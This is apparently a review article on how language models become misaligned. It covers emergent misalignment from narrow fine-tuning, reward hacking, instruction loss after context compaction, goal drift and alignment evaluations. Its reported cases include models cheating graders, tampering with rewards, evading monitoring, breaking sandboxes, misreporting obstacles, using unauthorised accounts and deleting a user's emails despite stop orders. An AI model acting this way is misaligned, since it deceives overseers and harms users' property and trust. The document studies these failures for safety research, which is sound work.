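In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than absurd ones. When asked how to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

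Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Fine-tuning on written examples might pass on a malicious tone along with the errors, but a reward is only one number per answer. From this they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In one case, training on only about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

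The spread need not involve anything harmful. Astral Codex Ten describes a follow-up in which models learned to use 19th-century names for birds and then expressed 19th-century opinions about women. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that good behaviour can spread similarly.

### Why the lesson spreads

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation, inference and accumulation. According to the inference account, the model treats its training examples as evidence about what sort of author would have written them, and then writes as that author on every topic. Suppose a malicious programmer always leaves security holes and a careless one does so in one task out of ten. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so six in a row would turn initial odds of a million to one against malice into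 even odds. If the user has asked for insecure code for a course, a helpful programmer would also supply it every time, so the examples would be no evidence of malice. The account therefore explains why the educational control mattered, although fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation. According to the accumulation account, the weight changes that serve the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

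Wang and colleagues looked for something like a persona behind the models' answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad advice, and tested the effect of artificially strengthening each one. The feature with the strongest effect corresponded to what they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

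Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content did. Training examples in which the assistant behaves like a villain are therefore probably a greater concern than occasional villains in ordinary text.

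Nadaf's own experiment produced what looks like the strongest evidence for the inference account, but the result has another possible explanation. Removing a small set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which may be why the misaligned answers disappeared. The educational control did not work in this model as it had in the larger ones Betley and colleagues tested. Misaligned answers made up 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version, so the code's stated purpose does not protect every model.

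The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the persona explanations depend on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations. That is a fair criticism of names like "toxic persona", but strengthening or weakening a feature changes the model's answers whatever researchers call the feature.

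### Training on tasks with loopholes

Developers train models on coding tasks whose tests a model can cheat, whereas none would deliberately train a product on bad medical advice. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 on what such coding tasks teach. Researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to deceive people about its aims, fake compliance with safety rules and undermine safety research it had been asked to help with, although nobody had trained it to do so.

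After further training on human ratings, the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned in programming work. We would expect this from the coverage argument if the ratings were mostly about conversation.

Misalignment increased when the training instructions strictly forbade reward hacking and the model learned to hack anyway, and it fell sharply when the instructions allowed hacking. This resembles Betley and colleagues' educational control. When hacking is forbidden, a model that hacks is practising disobedience as well as cheating, but with permission it is only following instructions.

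Because of the hints, it is unclear how often ordinary training would start this process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a test closer to normal practice. The company trained a model in the class of its large Opus models on 80 of its own training environments that a model had already exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. Researchers then gave the trained model simulated tasks in which another language model simulated every tool. The trained model was strongly motivated to get high scores, and to get them it attacked simulated computer systems, tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring.

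In the cybersecurity simulations, the model misbehaved more than it had before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change. It does not show how large the effect would be in ordinary training, because all 80 environments were known to be exploitable. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it was using for its products in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10 percent, for problems that included broken tasks as well as loopholes.

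Astral Codex Ten points out that on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model was no worse than an ordinary Opus, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things only after researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Wang and colleagues had studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Training on cheating at graded tasks therefore seems to cause less widespread misbehaviour than training on bad advice, at least in these models. The blog post suggests this may be because the model treats cheating a grader as serving an acceptable purpose, like the code for a security course.

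Anthropic also found a mild case of this while training a real product, its model Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the model started addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer", even when the task had never mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless case that reached the public, in which ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit was most common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the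 rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for a playful style. The company found that in 76.2 percent of its datasets, the reward tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same tasks without them. This began as an outer gap, because the designers wanted playfulness and the reward also favored mentions of goblins.

The habit then spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. As creature words became more common during training under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions, although from a lower starting point. OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. The company found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often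 than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so OpenAI's coding tool needed an extra instruction to suppress the creature words.

OpenAI's data cannot fully separate direct transfer between contexts from the effect of copied examples. The increase without the Nerdy instructions suggests direct transfer, but the goblins in GPT-5.5 may come largely from copied examples.

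### Habits or reward-seeking?

These results bear on a dispute about what models learn from reinforcement learning. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is not the trained agent's goal. The algorithm uses reward to change the weights, which strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action. In his view, the agent ends up with a collection of habits and preferences and has no particular reason to value the reward itself.

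Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future systems based mainly on reinforcement learning, is more pessimistic about where such training leads. He agrees that an agent need not want the reward signal itself. If the reward comes when someone presses a red button, he expects the agent to want the button pressed, and to seize control of it if it can, but not necessarily to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it. He is considering agents that keep learning while they work and get nearly all their tendencies from reinforcement learning, whereas today's language models get most of theirs from pre-training.

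*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that reinforcement learning probably converges on reward-seeking even where cheating is impossible, because working out what earns the reward is a quick way to get it. Finding out what the grader rewards helps with every task, unlike narrower habits such as checking a function's edge cases. The post adds that training for helpful and considerate behaviour somewhat counteracts this.

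The CoinRun agent fits Turner's view well. It ran past the coin, the only source of reward, and through the wall to a place where it had never earned anything. But a small network trained on one game had no need for a concept of reward, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a language model that has read about reinforcement learning. The language model's mentions of goblins also fit Turner's view, since a model trying to earn the Nerdy reward would have had no reason to mention them when that reward did not apply.

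Anthropic's model trained on loopholes is harder to describe as a set of fixed habits. It adapted long sequences of actions to whatever would raise its score, and what it would do changed when a grader was present. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises, tries to reconcile the two patterns by proposing that reflexes that need no planning, such as a writing tic, spread from training into everything a model does, while planned pursuit of a score stays in situations that look graded. This matches the goblins and the loophole experiment, but it is based largely on nostalgebraist's everyday use of two models. It also fits less well with Anthropic's 2025 model, which deceived people about its aims.

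### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A visible grader could also trigger a habit, so it does not prove that a model is trying to satisfy the grader. A better test is to change what the model believes the grader wants and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in four steps:

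1. They chose two incompatible ways of doing a task, such as two styles of writing a loop in Python.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward style $f$ and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of using $f$ from the first copy's.

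$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. If a model writes loops in style $f$ 70 percent of the time out of habit, both copies should do so at that rate, and the gap should be zero. If the first copy uses $f$ 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. The test gives the two authorities opposing preferences because a model that learned only that graders like $f$ might reasonably infer that users like it too.

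Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what graders reward also affected whether it kept this promise much more at the late stage than at the early one.

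They also checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, on which the hacking training had a weaker effect. The unmodified model's 33-point gap suggests that a model can noticeably favour the grader without any special training to hack.

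These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves only fixed habits, since a fixed habit would not reverse when the grader's supposed preference reversed. They do not refute Turner's main claim, because a policy that has learned to find out what the grader prefers and act on it might still not pursue the reward number, just as Byrnes's agent tries to get the button pressed and ignores the wire. The o3 result also comes from a single run, and later safety training might have reduced the gap before release.

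In their definition, Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle this. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before alignment training, responded to almost any mention of reward with long, nested speculation about what its developers wanted it to think. The reasoning was so convoluted that it would support nearly any interpretation.

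## Studies of long runs: how recent context displaces the original instruction

An agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so any alignment gap that opens during the run comes from the text in the context window or from chance in token sampling. The text in the window is also the agent's only link to the world and the user, so the user's answer to a question can affect the agent only if the agent asks and the answer enters the window.

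### What attention does with an old instruction

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention units, called heads. To help predict the next token, a head gives every token $i$ in the window a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a 20-token instruction sits in a window of 200,000 tokens. If every token has the same score, the instruction receives 20/200,000, or 0.01 percent, of the head's weight. For the instruction to receive half, each of its tokens needs a score higher than the others' by $\ln(199{,}980/20)$, or about 9.2. In a window of 2,000 tokens, an advantage of 4.6 is enough. An instruction with that smaller advantage would fall from half of the head's weight to about 1 percent as the window filled from 2,000 to 200,000 tokens.

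Trained attention gives some tokens much more weight than others. An earlier token's score depends on how well a vector computed from it matches one computed at the current position, and training adjusts how both are computed so that useful tokens score higher. Current models can find a single sentence in a very long document, which would be impossible if all tokens scored about the same.

A token's share of attention also differs from its influence. An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, so a token with 1 percent of the weight and a large vector can change the output more than a token with half the weight and a vector close to zero. Other heads may attend to the instruction, and later text may already contain it, for example where the agent has restated the rule. To measure the instruction's influence, researchers have to change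 or remove it and see whether the agent's action changes.

### Context compaction

The easiest case to test is an instruction that has left the context window. When a run grows too long, most scaffolds use context compaction: the scaffold asks the model to summarise its work, discards the history and continues from the summary. This typically happens when the window is 90 to 95 percent full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make it less accurate. Some designs, such as *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on runs with compaction, keep the original task prompt next to the summary. Even then, a rule that the user adds later survives only if the summary includes it.

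An accident in February 2026 made the problem widely known. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting emails, and she ran to her computer to stop it. Her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, was that the request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

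Yue's account is first-hand, but it leaves the cause partly open. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going when she objected. According to Willison's description of her screenshots, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, while it went on running commands. The scaffold may not have passed her messages to the model in time, or the model may have received them and carried on.

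Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the situation with an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They instructed it to suggest email deletions but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it into a summary and sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 percent). In the 25 sessions where the instruction survived, it deleted emails in 2 (8 percent).

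The 100 sessions came from only 20 random seeds, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would. Losing the instruction was only part of the cause, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. In one session that they describe in detail, the summary had dropped the instruction and changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads such a summary alongside the repeated instruction has two conflicting descriptions of its task.

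A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that the agent would have started deleting anyway as the run went on. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, controlled for this by making the same forbidden request with and without compaction. In one scenario, a rule bans emails to outside addresses and the user then asks for one. Across seven models and nine such tasks, agents never broke a rule that was still in their context, but they broke it in 30 percent of attempts after compaction. Chen then edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in none of the runs with the full history, in 60 percent of those with a summary that omitted the rule, and in none of those with the rule put back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

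Which model writes the summary can matter more than which model uses it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of attempts when working from its own summaries and in 53 percent when working from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The type of rule also matters, as compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow without instructions.

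Chen's 30 percent comes from very short summaries. When the limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23 to 88 percent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. Estimates of how many instructions survive also vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that an average of only 17 percent survived, but they mostly tested smaller open-weight models and inserted the rules into long conversations about other things. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81 percent of users' requirements. It lost only 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

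Salle and colleagues also ran leading models on long benchmark tasks. In one, the agent must rebuild a program under three rules. It may not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. The summary prompt explicitly asked the model to include constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary of a run left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Part of this increase may reflect which models reached a tenth summary, because the models produced summaries at different rates and differed greatly in how many rules they left out. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

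These losses hardly affected the benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether the researchers compacted their contexts often or rarely. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, whereas a ban on using the internet exists only in the context. Developers who tuned compaction by task score would therefore have little reason to preserve such bans.

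Lost rules do not explain all the rule-breaking in long runs, however. Where agents cheated on the program-rebuilding task, they began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in context. Salle and colleagues suggest that rule-breaking may even cause rules to be lost, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

### Instructions that are still in the window

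In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information near the beginning or end. This suggests that models would use the first instruction of a run fairly well. Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in summaries, which generally kept an instruction more often when it came later in the conversation. They attribute this to later instructions being closer to the request for a summary.

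In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether agents keep following rules without any compaction. Agents read eight formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging session and wrote a report after 5 to 25 turns. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline.

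Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, as in the arithmetic above, but one of the paper's controls suggests that dilution is not the full explanation. In two other models, Gamage compared adding descriptions of cloud-computing tools with adding slightly longer neutral material. The content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 percent of the harmful effect. If the decline came only from added length, the neutral material should have been at least as harmful.

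Another plausible explanation for the difference between requirements and prohibitions is that following a requirement leaves visible examples in the context. Each reply that includes the incident number adds one more. Following a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, and a single reply that breaks the ban provides a pattern to copy.

### Goal drift

Copying also seems to play a part in goal drift, a gradual move away from the assigned goal or its limits during one long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that contained arguments for the opposite goal, profit, but no orders to change. The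 main drift score is the drop in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when it is under this pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt merely stated the assigned goal of profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced them. A harder version told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to cutting emissions, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, including some after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. Agents drifted more often by failing to sell old shares than by buying new ones that conflicted with the goal.

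To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance from the instruction was not enough to produce it. They also tried keeping the user's messages but replacing the agent's own replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This evidence is weakened by the fact that an agent that copied the nonsense made no trades and received the highest drift score without pursuing any rival goal. Most of the correlations with the original results were also not statistically significant.

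In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had each model continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several models kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Others, such as the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, typically named the right goal but did not pursue it effectively.

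The result depends on the task and the wording of the prompt. When the task was to put emergency-room patients in order, most models recovered from the same kind of inherited record. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task was less ambiguous. In the trading task, GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after the prompt specified that the budget included shares it already held, so some of what looked like drift may have been a different reading of the instruction.

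The newer models resisted direct pressure better than the older ones, but several models from 2025 still copied a bad start. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which date from early 2026, could finish their tasks despite compaction but still lost prohibitions. These studies do not include the models released in autumn 2026, so their figures may overstate the problem for the newest agents.

### In-context reward hacking

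Newer text can also change an agent's behaviour by telling it what works. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, calls one result of this in-context reward hacking. An agent acts, sees the effect of its action and adjusts its next attempt, with no change to its weights. Let $w_t$ be the state of the world after $t$ rounds, $R$ the stated objective and $S$ the amount of harmful side effects. In-context reward hacking occurs over $n$ rounds if

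$$R(w_0) < R(w_n) \quad \text{and} \quad S(w_0) < S(w_n).$$

In Pan's example, a user asks an agent based on GPT-3.5 to send 332 dollars to someone called John:

1. The agent tries to pay from the user's savings account and gets an error message because the balance is too low.
2. It tries to add 1,000 dollars to the account and gets a second error because the bank details are invalid.
3. It lists the linked accounts and finds a checking account.
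4. It pays John from the checking account, which the user had not authorised.

The agent met the objective, $R$, by paying the bill, but $S$ went from no unauthorised payments to one. The instruction to pay John stayed in the model's context throughout, and no written rule limited which accounts it could use. Each error message made the obvious next step less likely to work, so the model assigned more probability to alternatives, and eventually chose one the user would have refused. The agent would have appeared safe in a test where the first payment succeeded.

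Pan ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 144 simulated tasks with deliberately added errors. The agents completed more tasks as they worked around the errors, but they also broke more serious constraints. Later parts of a run differ from earlier parts in other ways, so comparing them can't show that the errors were responsible. Pan therefore also varied the probability of an error, and GPT-3.5 violated more constraints when errors were more common.

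In another experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets about 100 news stories to make them more engaging. GPT-3.5 judged whether each new version was better than the last, and the winner became the starting point for the next round. Both engagement and toxicity rose. An instruction to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but did not remove it, and the effect was stronger in larger Claude 3 models than in smaller ones. No real readers took part, so the experiment shows optimisation for engagement as judged by a model. All these models are several generations old.

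This is an outer gap that appears during use. As in the boat race, the designers' objective leaves something out, but here the agent searches within its context window, instead of during training, for a way to exploit the omission.

### Telling the causes apart

From outside, an agent that has forgotten an instruction looks much like one that still has it but gives newer text more weight, or one that has changed its reading of what the instruction means. Restarting the run with the instruction repeated at the end, as in the earlier disk-space example, shows that the instruction had lost its influence. It does not show why, since repetition could help in all three cases. Combining several tests on copies of the same run gives a better answer:

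| Test | Forgotten | Outweighed | Reinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the context for the instruction | Missing | Present | Present, perhaps in altered words |
| Ask the agent to state it | Cannot | States it correctly | May describe a different rule |
| Add a reminder that does not repeat it | Little change | Better compliance | Little change |
| Clarify what it means | Helps by restoring it | May help by adding emphasis | Better compliance |

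Chen and Wang and colleagues applied the first test to summaries. Zhu and Yuan (2026) used the second in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. They gave seven models a standing rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, then asked questions that invited longer answers. At each test point they split the conversation into two copies, asking the model to state the rule in one and answer the next question in the other. In 88.6 percent of failures, the model could state the rule that it had broken in the other copy.

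Average success stayed between 90 and 92 percent from turn 3 to turn 12, so conversation length made little difference over that range. The figures imply about 79 failures in 875 answers, about 47 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other models still recalled the rule correctly in 84.4 percent of their failures. But a direct question about a rule draws attention to it, so correct recall doesn't show that the rule was affecting the model's other answers.

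*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) provides an example of the third test. Adding tasks to a prompt reduced compliance with its formatting instructions. One extra sentence, asking the model to remember all the formatting instructions above, raised compliance from 67–87 percent to 90–100 percent. The sentence did not repeat the instructions, so the models must still have been able to use the original text.

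Reinterpretation is the hardest of the three to isolate. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they performed 39 percent worse on average when users revealed a request over several turns than when they gave it all at once. The models often guessed the missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it. Their own earlier guesses outweighed newer information from the user, so the most recent text does not always have the most influence.

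*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes this decline to a mismatch between what users express and what models take them to mean. When an added step rewrote the user's input to make the intention clear, performance recovered substantially. This is evidence that models reinterpret the original instruction rather than lack the ability to follow it. It does not fully rule out that recent context outweighs the instruction, because a clear rewrite can also make a neglected requirement more prominent.

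More than one of these causes could explain Yue's case. The agent may have forgotten her request to wait because compaction removed it, or the request may have remained in the context but carried less weight than a leftover instruction to be proactive. A copy of the context from just before the first deletion would show whether the request was still there.

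## Evaluations: how often current models depart from intent

Most of the experiments described so far used artificial pressures or older models, so they show how a gap can open but not how often it does in current models. To estimate that, developers and government institutes give current models tasks in which departures from the designers' intentions can be detected, then count the attempts in which one occurs. These alignment evaluations measure what the agent did during the task, not whether it finished, as a capability test would, so an agent that tries honestly and fails can still get a perfect score.

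### How the tests work

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat on programming tasks that they can't pass honestly. It takes existing tasks and alters the automatic tests so that they contradict the written specification. An agent can then pass only by breaking the specification, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and nobody has to judge the agent's motives. On one version, based on repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks. That model is more than a year old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. The instructions must also make clear whether the specification or the tests take priority, because an agent that doesn't know may guess wrong.

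Other tasks can be solved honestly, but cheating is easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied this in its cybersecurity tests, described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, somewhere in a simulated computer environment. It is allowed to hack, but only within set limits. AISI counts an attempt as cheating if the model takes a shortcut to the goal by acting outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. Common examples are searching the internet for the solution, attacking the machine the model runs on, and probing the evaluation software to see if it will leak the answer.

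Evaluators can also forbid the quickest route and see whether the agent takes it anyway. Suppose an agent has to repair a broken service, and its instructions forbid using other people's credentials. It then finds an administrator's password that would let it finish at once. If it uses the password, it fails the test, even if the repair is perfect. Because the rule is written in the instructions, ignorance is a less likely explanation for breaking it. But such a test doesn't cover the many limits that people intend and never write down.

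Realistic tasks in which an agent could cause damage are a better test of whether it respects unwritten limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in web browsing and office settings, where failures include unauthorised transactions, lost data and excessive access. An agent can complete the assignment and still fail, so evaluators have to inspect the files and accounts as well as the finished work. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to fail in these ways than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

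In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI groups its tests by the type of failure:

- getting around an explicit denial, or attacking systems outside the task
- hiding or misrepresenting obstacles that kept the model from finishing
- destroying data, exposing sensitive information or exceeding permissions in realistic work
- carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents
- breaking the principles of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave

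### Recent rates

All five models AISI tested attempted to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol followed at 12.6 percent, according to 0dev's *UK AI Safety Institute reports cheating behaviors in frontier AI models*, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published capability results. It found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and infers that the details of training matter a good deal.

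Another language model classified each run based on its reasoning and actions. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases, but they are lower bounds only if false alarms are fewer than misses. Suppose a monitor misses a fifth of all cheating and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs. It would understate a true rate of 10 percent as 8.9 percent, but overstate a true rate of 2 percent as 2.6 percent. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, so its double-digit rates are probably underestimates, but treating the measured rate as a lower bound would be riskier for a model that rarely cheats.

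AISI also accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that it had no solution. The model kept looking for one, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage. A correctly configured version of the test would have given the model less reason to try this.

When asked whether they had cheated, models did not consistently admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Some called it permitted, which AISI says may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was only partly useful, because it often left the cheating out. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

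In November 2026, Anthropic tested a different kind of boundary by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, against 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The 3.1 percent is not directly comparable with AISI's 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview, because AISI's figure is a share of hacking exercises and the two tests count different actions as failures. The comparison within Anthropic's test is more useful, and the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is too large for a small change in counting to explain.

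Progress is less steady on OpenAI's broader measure, compliance with its Model Spec. OpenAI reports that compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, but the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. In the system card for its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reports that they performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

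Fixed tests like these can only find failures that someone thought to test for. OpenAI therefore also uses auditor agents, which change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. They also found models inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because an auditor searches for conditions that produce failures, its success rate doesn't show how often users will encounter those failures. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests that can be used to compare models.

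### Why a rate depends on the test

A model's failure rate depends on its prompt, its tools and the amount of work it does. Zhong and colleagues found that cheating on impossible tasks varied with the wording of the prompt, the agent's access to the tests and whether it could try again after seeing the results. Anthropic has warned that safety results may also change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open questions, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

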